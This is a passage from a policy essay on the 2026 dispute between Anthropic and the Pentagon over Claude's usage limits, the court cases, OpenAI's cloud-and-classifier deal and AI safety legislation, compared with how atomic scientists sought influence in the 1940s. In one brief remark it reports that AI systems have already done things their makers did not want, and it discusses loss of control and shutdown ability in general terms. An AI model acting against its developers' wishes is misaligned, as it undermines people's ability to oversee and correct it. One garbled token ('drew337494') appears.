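Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

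### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. According to The Intercept (2026), he said the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. Anthropic had just lost government business over nearly the same limits. OpenAI (2026) named a third limit, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

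| | Pentagon's demand | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | "All lawful uses" | Most uses, with two prohibitions | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law and established safety protocols |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Whatever the law allows | Prohibited by contract | A company red line, with references to current law in the contract |
| Autonomous weapons | Whatever the law allows | Prohibited by contract | A company red line, with references to current law and policy in the contract |
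| Means of enforcement | None for the vendor | The contract alone | Cloud-only deployment, with OpenAI's own safety software and staff |

OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused and relied on engineering instead. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field where they might guide a weapon. It also runs classifiers, programs that check how people use the models, and says these let it verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines.

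In principle, this gives OpenAI a way to notice violations, which Anthropic never had. But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the checks work, as The Intercept complained, and trust it to enforce them against a customer that had just punished a competitor. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge.

The wording about law is the weaker part. The contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", according to OpenAI's published answers, which drew337494 quotes in the blog post *Perfectly Transparent*. A future Congress or a new Pentagon policy therefore would not loosen the contract, but this wording does not address Amodei's worry that the law already allowed too much.

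OpenAI used its access to the government on its rival's behalf. It told officials that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, but the government kept the label.

Other companies accepted similar wording. Hiru News carried a Reuters report that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX but not Anthropic, to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

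### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, as the company explains in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). It challenged the designation made under a procurement statute before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the other designation, made under a 2018 supply chain security act, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

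The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in their personal capacities. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government. Support from so many former defense officials did little to help Anthropic with the officials in charge in 2026.

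Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case went on, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had largely dropped its argument about sabotage. Anthropic had shown that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's remaining argument was that officials did not trust the company, partly because it criticized them in public. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

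The appeals court, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation, reasoning that one company's financial loss mattered less than judges interfering in how the military gets AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

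Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. Officials who feared sabotage would not have threatened to requisition Claude in February or come close to signing a contract for it in March. The appeals court's concern about reliability is reasonable, since an army needs to know its tools will work. But that is a reason to buy from another supplier, which the Pentagon could always have done and Anthropic had offered to help with.

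On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. By then, the two sides had not announced a settlement.

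The Pentagon did not wait for the courts before moving its classified AI work off Anthropic. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of it had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever one thought of the dispute, and he was right. Having several suppliers also makes it much harder for any one of them to insist on conditions.

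Other officials still wanted Anthropic's products. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it to selected partners for finding weaknesses in software. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency started using the model around the same time. Anthropic seems to have regained access to officials because it had a useful new product, after three months of careful emails had failed to preserve that access.

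Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the customer they were meant to restrict. It also won a ruling that may protect other critics of the government if it is upheld on appeal. The company told Lin that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone if the government's measures came back into force, and a smaller company might not have been able to refuse the government's demands.

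### Employees and former employees

The largest public campaign by AI workers began on 28 July 2026. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The ability to slow down is a smaller request than a slowdown, and it is easier for an official to grant, because a government can pay for research on such tools without first deciding whether to use them.

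Former employees also spoke out, often more bluntly. In September a former Anthropic researcher's post about AI killing everyone by 2030 spread widely. When reporters asked Michael about it, he attributed the warning to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could handle any harms (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Michael doesn't speak for every security official, but his indifference mattered because he ran the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies.

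The campaigners did better with politicians. Candidates of both parties talked about AI before the congressional elections of November 2026, though mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups that favor safety rules had done well. It also doubted that AI had decided many votes, so the new Congress has less reason to help these groups than they might hope.

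### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

Company leaders bargained directly with the White House. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

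Anthropic promised the White House that it would submit to audits while it was suing the Pentagon for calling it a security risk. Through the accord, the administration got commitments from the leading companies without needing a law, and the companies kept a say in how to carry them out. Agreeing to outside audits is still a real concession, because it lets someone who doesn't work for the company examine its controls. Its value will depend on the January standards and on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

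Amodei wanted something stricter. He had called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he set out a law for the leading laboratories:

- They would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing.
- Evaluators would work inside the laboratories.
- The government could block a training run that it considered too risky.
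- A laboratory would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

He did not want a general pause. The waiting period is the part most relevant to loss of control, because it would give people time to examine a model before it helps design its successor. It would also give the government far more power over Anthropic than Hegseth had asked for in February, though that power would apply to the company's research, not its customers' use of Claude.

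David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei runs a large laboratory, which can afford auditors and resident evaluators much more easily than a new one can. But a compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models and the most to gain from using them immediately. Congress could also address much of Sacks's objection by applying the rules only to companies that train the most powerful models, as Amodei proposed.

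By early December Amodei had argued with the White House but had not got a law passed. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. Transformer wrote that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

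## Whether the atomic precedent carries over to AI

Writers on AI have used the history of the bomb to recommend policies ranging from keeping research secret to setting up a world authority. In a 2025 review, Hatz found 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Most are about treaties, deterrence, inspection agencies or safety regulation. Only a few focus on the early years, when scientists tried to influence a government that already wanted the weapon.

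Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also informative. That is true of institutions, but the differences are a bigger problem for a researcher choosing between a Pentagon committee and a petition, who needs to know whether the conditions that made one of them work in 1945 still exist.

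### Foresight, secrecy and the race with Germany

Szilard, the usual example of a scientist who saw a danger early and reduced it, had mixed results, according to *New report* (2015). The report is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of an investigation by Katja Grace, which it published. Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but this neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of American nuclear work.

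Szilard did better when he asked other physicists not to publish. Ord (2022) describes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* how Szilard got Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which was vulnerable to attack. But Ord adds that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite figures in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently did not notice, so Fermi's silence may have made no difference.

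Besides advising from inside or campaigning in public, AI researchers could withhold dangerous results, as Szilard urged physicists to do with fission in 1939. This would probably be harder for AI researchers, because knowledge of AI is spread much more widely than knowledge of fission was then. Even the physicists' agreement largely collapsed when one French physicist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, refused to join it.

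Ord draws another lesson from Soviet spying. As Hatz summarizes it, a laboratory should not put off safety research until just before it builds powerful AI, because rivals will stay close behind even if its security matches that of Los Alamos. The lesson carries over well, since it depends only on companies keeping secrets no better than the wartime Army did.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy makes governments worse at thinking. In January 1946 American war planners, who knew little about the size of the arsenal, drew up a plan that required 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, when the country had fewer than ten. An AI researcher who wants officials to make good decisions therefore has a reason to keep as much of the discussion as possible in the open.

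Scientists first got officials' attention by warning about a rival, Germany. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew, and he is probably right. But the project continued after Germany surrendered. AI researchers who warn officials about China should likewise expect that the officials may keep the program even if China turns out to be far behind.

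### Windows for radical proposals

Zaidi and Dafoe find some hope in the United States' 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. They think governments will consider ideas that would normally seem naive when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. Both conditions held after Hiroshima.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise reformers to seek support from realists, meaning officials who care mainly about national power. These officials are often senior enough to get a plan adopted, but they abandon it easily. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for officials who are about to retire, because they may want a legacy and have little to lose. Their example is Stimson, who in September 1945 urged the Cabinet to offer the Soviet Union a pact under which it would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree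 not to use its own bombs. But Stimson then retired and could not defend the idea. Oppenheimer had been relying on him that same month and gained little from his support.

AI may not produce a chance for reform like the one in 1946. The nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda suggested that AI may have no "Hiroshima moment" and may spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did. His paper, written for a February 2026 roundtable, appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). If he is right, reformers will probably get several smaller chances, after an accident or an election, and will need proposals ready for each.

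Participants doubted that anyone could build a full AI equivalent of the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They preferred to start with small agreements and voluntary commitments. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on the Baruch Plan, likewise concludes that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. This seems right for treaties, but it is less clear that AI researchers should ask their own government only for small measures, since a bold proposal can make a moderate one look acceptable.

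### Does influence require holding the decision?

The boldest conclusion comes from Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, in a report called *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, quotes it: "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker." If this is right, an AI researcher should neither advise the Pentagon nor campaign against it, but look for a job with authority. The argument has four steps:

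1. Szilard and Bohr had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people.
2. They did not get what they wanted.
3. They failed because other people held the decisions.
4. Therefore these advantages are not enough, and reliable influence requires holding the decision.

The description in the first step fits Bohr better than Szilard. One reader replied to Langosco that officials saw the scientists as experts on building the bomb, not on using it. Byrnes's account of meeting Szilard in 1945 supports this. Szilard had proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly, and Byrnes wrote that "his desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me." So Szilard had access to Byrnes but lacked the kind of expertise that Byrnes respected.

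The claim that the scientists failed is true of the bombing of Japan and of international control, but not of the Atomic Energy Act. The campaigners had no vote in Congress, yet they helped defeat the War Department's bill and got a civilian commission. Lerangis more or less accepts this in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), where he calls the result "civilian—but not scientist—control". The scientists lost on secrecy, the part of the Act that mattered most to their own work, but they still influenced the law.

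The test ban is a weaker counterexample, because Kennedy already wanted a treaty and Khrushchev had to change his mind. But Kennedy's science adviser thought the protesters, who held no office, had persuaded Kennedy. Szilard may also have had a late success. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* recounts that in 1960 he proposed to Khrushchev a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and that the two governments later set up the "Hot Line". This does not prove that his proposal led to it.

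The third step is the weakest, because people who held office failed at many of the same things. Byrnes's first attempt at international control, in late 1945, went badly partly because he had left out powerful congressmen, who then undermined it. Lilienthal chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and he and most of its members opposed the hydrogen bomb, but they lost. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests and got only a partial ban. Several people usually share an important decision in Washington, so becoming one of them improves a person's odds of influencing it but does not make that influence reliable.

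Langosco accepts only a milder version of the thesis, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institution they are dealing with. Vannevar Bush is the best evidence for this. In 1940 he wanted a wartime research body that would report directly to the President. He first won over people in the military, Congress and the administration, above all Roosevelt's close adviser Harry Hopkins, and then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. He later admitted to making an "end run" around the established channels, but once in charge he insisted that others use them. When Ernest Lawrence pressed him to speed up work on uranium, Bush told him to make his complaints through the committee or be "utterly on the outside".

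Bush's knowledge of the institution helped him most when nobody powerful disagreed with him. He did well when he asked to organize research, which few officials wanted to do themselves. He did much worse in July 1945, when he asked the War Department to give up its seats on the atomic commission.

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, held no post in the American government. In 1941 he flew to the United States to find out why nobody had acted on a British report about the bomb. He discovered that the head of the American uranium committee had filed it away. He told Lawrence about the results, and both men pushed for action. Ord credits them with bringing about the American commitment. Palladium instead credits the official copy of the report, which Bush waited for before he went to Roosevelt. In both accounts, the decisive push came from people outside the American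 government.

Lerangis also asks whether Szilard would have kept control of the bomb if he had built it in an organization of his own, or would have "simply lost a bigger fight". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest answer so far. The company's leaders could decide what they would sell, but not what their competitors would sell, and the Pentagon bought from those competitors.

### Six conditions, then and now

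The atomic scientists' strategies worked under some conditions and failed under others, and AI researchers face a different mix of them.

The government owned the bomb, the laboratories and the secrets, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems and are spending far more. The roundtable's figures were less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, evidently in modern dollars, and more than $400 billion for AI data centers. Some participants complained that people in Washington obscure this difference when they cite the Manhattan Project as a model for AI.

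An adviser to the Pentagon can influence what the department buys and how it uses those purchases, but has little say over what a company trains. Changing that takes a decision by the company or a law, so private ownership makes campaigning more useful than advising the government. A senior researcher can also try to influence the company from inside. Matias says people should ask how such insiders got their position and who benefits from their claims, and warns that companies can steer policy if they get to define words like "safety". A researcher who owns shares in an AI company should expect the same questions.

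**Whether researchers can withhold their labor.** Resignations did nothing to slow the Manhattan Project, but the German program suffered badly from a lack of people. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 emigrated, and Ord thinks the shortage of exceptional scientists may have made a German bomb impractical. Most of the emigrants left to escape persecution, not to withhold their labor, and several then helped the British and American programs.

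AI researchers can leave more easily than wartime physicists could, and can usually say why they left. But a researcher who leaves alone will probably be replaced, and one who joins a competitor strengthens it. To have much effect, many people at several companies would have to act together, which takes public organizing. This is a reason to campaign, and to do it soon, because AI systems are taking over more of the research, which makes researchers easier to replace.

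After August 1945 nobody had to prove that atomic bombs could destroy cities, and in the 1950s campaigners could point to milk contaminated with radioactive strontium from weapons tests. Zaidi and Dafoe expect the accident risks of AI to seem more subtle, or even fantastic. AI systems have already done things their makers did not want, but no incident has settled whether people could lose control of them.

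For now this favors working inside, particularly on testing, because government testers can examine a model before release and may find evidence that would convince a skeptical official. The public will learn of that evidence only if the testers are allowed to publish it. Even a clear demonstration does not settle what should be done. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long.

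The Federation's early message was effective partly because most Manhattan Project scientists agreed that the secret of the bomb would not last and that there was no defense against it. Hatz finds that the lack of a similar consensus on AI is among the differences between the two cases that researchers mention most often. This weakens a public campaign, because opponents can find an expert who is not worried.

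Disagreement among experts hurts secret advice even more than it hurts public campaigning. In 1949, officials who wanted the hydrogen bomb could turn to Teller and Lawrence, and the scientists who opposed it never got to answer them in public. In 1969 and 1970, scientists could correct the Pentagon's account of their views in open hearings. So disagreement favors campaigning over secret advice, provided campaigners say which of their claims most of their colleagues would accept.

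Whether researchers can do more as insiders or as campaigners depends partly on whether a law is pending. Insiders changed the War Department's bill in the summer of 1945, before outsiders knew it existed. Campaigners became important once the bill was in Congress, and they declined after the Act passed. The same order makes sense for AI. The White House's minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so people who can comment on drafts should do so now. If the new Congress that meets that month takes up a serious bill on AI safety, campaigning will become the better use of most researchers' time.

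**Whether officials want the capability itself.** Officials took the General Advisory Committee's advice to make more weapons but overruled its advice not to build the hydrogen bomb. The Pentagon now has what the Federation's paper calls an "AI-First" strategy, and treats adoption as a race. Advisers who recommend restraint will have an even harder time than Oppenheimer did, because he could argue that the country had enough atomic bombs without the hydrogen bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, while nobody can yet see a point at which further gains in AI would stop mattering much.

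This favors campaigning if the goal is for the military to do without some use of AI. It favors working inside if the goal is for the military's systems to obey their operators, because an official who wants a weapon also wants it to do what he tells it. People at the roundtable said that policymakers often do not understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers know too little about nuclear operations. A good adviser could help with both problems but should not expect too much. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon still wanted the restriction removed.

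### An advisory post on condition of silence

Suppose the Pentagon offers a seat on an advisory board to an AI company researcher who studies loss of control over AI. She would see classified plans for using AI in the field. In return, she could not speak publicly about military AI while she served.

The Scientific Panel had better terms than this in 1945, since its members could tell their colleagues about the committee they advised. They still answered a narrow question, whether a harmless demonstration could make Japan surrender. The Pentagon might similarly ask the researcher whether a system is accurate enough for a mission, and never ask whether its operators could shut it down. She should at least insist on the right to add questions to the agenda and to file a written dissent.

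The General Advisory Committee answered the larger question about the hydrogen bomb frankly, but its members then kept quiet while their opponents lobbied. An AI researcher would be in the same position if a contractor or a rival company lobbied against her advice.

Her silence would also let the Pentagon use her name. When a Pentagon official cited Wolfgang Panofsky as an outsider he had talked to about missile defense, Panofsky was free to tell the Senate how little that meant. Under the Pentagon's condition, the researcher could not correct a similar claim about her.

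An AI researcher who turns down a government post will know less about military plans. That hardly mattered to the scientists who went to Washington in October 1945, because they were arguing about a bill that anyone could read. It would matter more when no such bill is being debated. By 1951 the Federation of American Scientists could barely keep an office open, and a scientist who had refused a government post to work with it would have accomplished little.

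She should refuse the post on these terms, especially with a new Congress about to meet. But first she should propose that she protect classified facts, serve for a fixed term, and stay free to give her own opinions based on public information. Bethe had much the same freedom when he criticized missile defense in print in 1968. If the Pentagon accepts such an arrangement, the post is worth taking.

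She might reasonably accept complete silence in one case, when the board is about to advise on a specific technical matter, such as whether soldiers can reliably stop a system that the military plans to deploy within months. A public campaign would probably be too slow, and the official in charge would have his own reasons to want an honest answer. She should then agree to a short appointment and leave when the board has given its advice.
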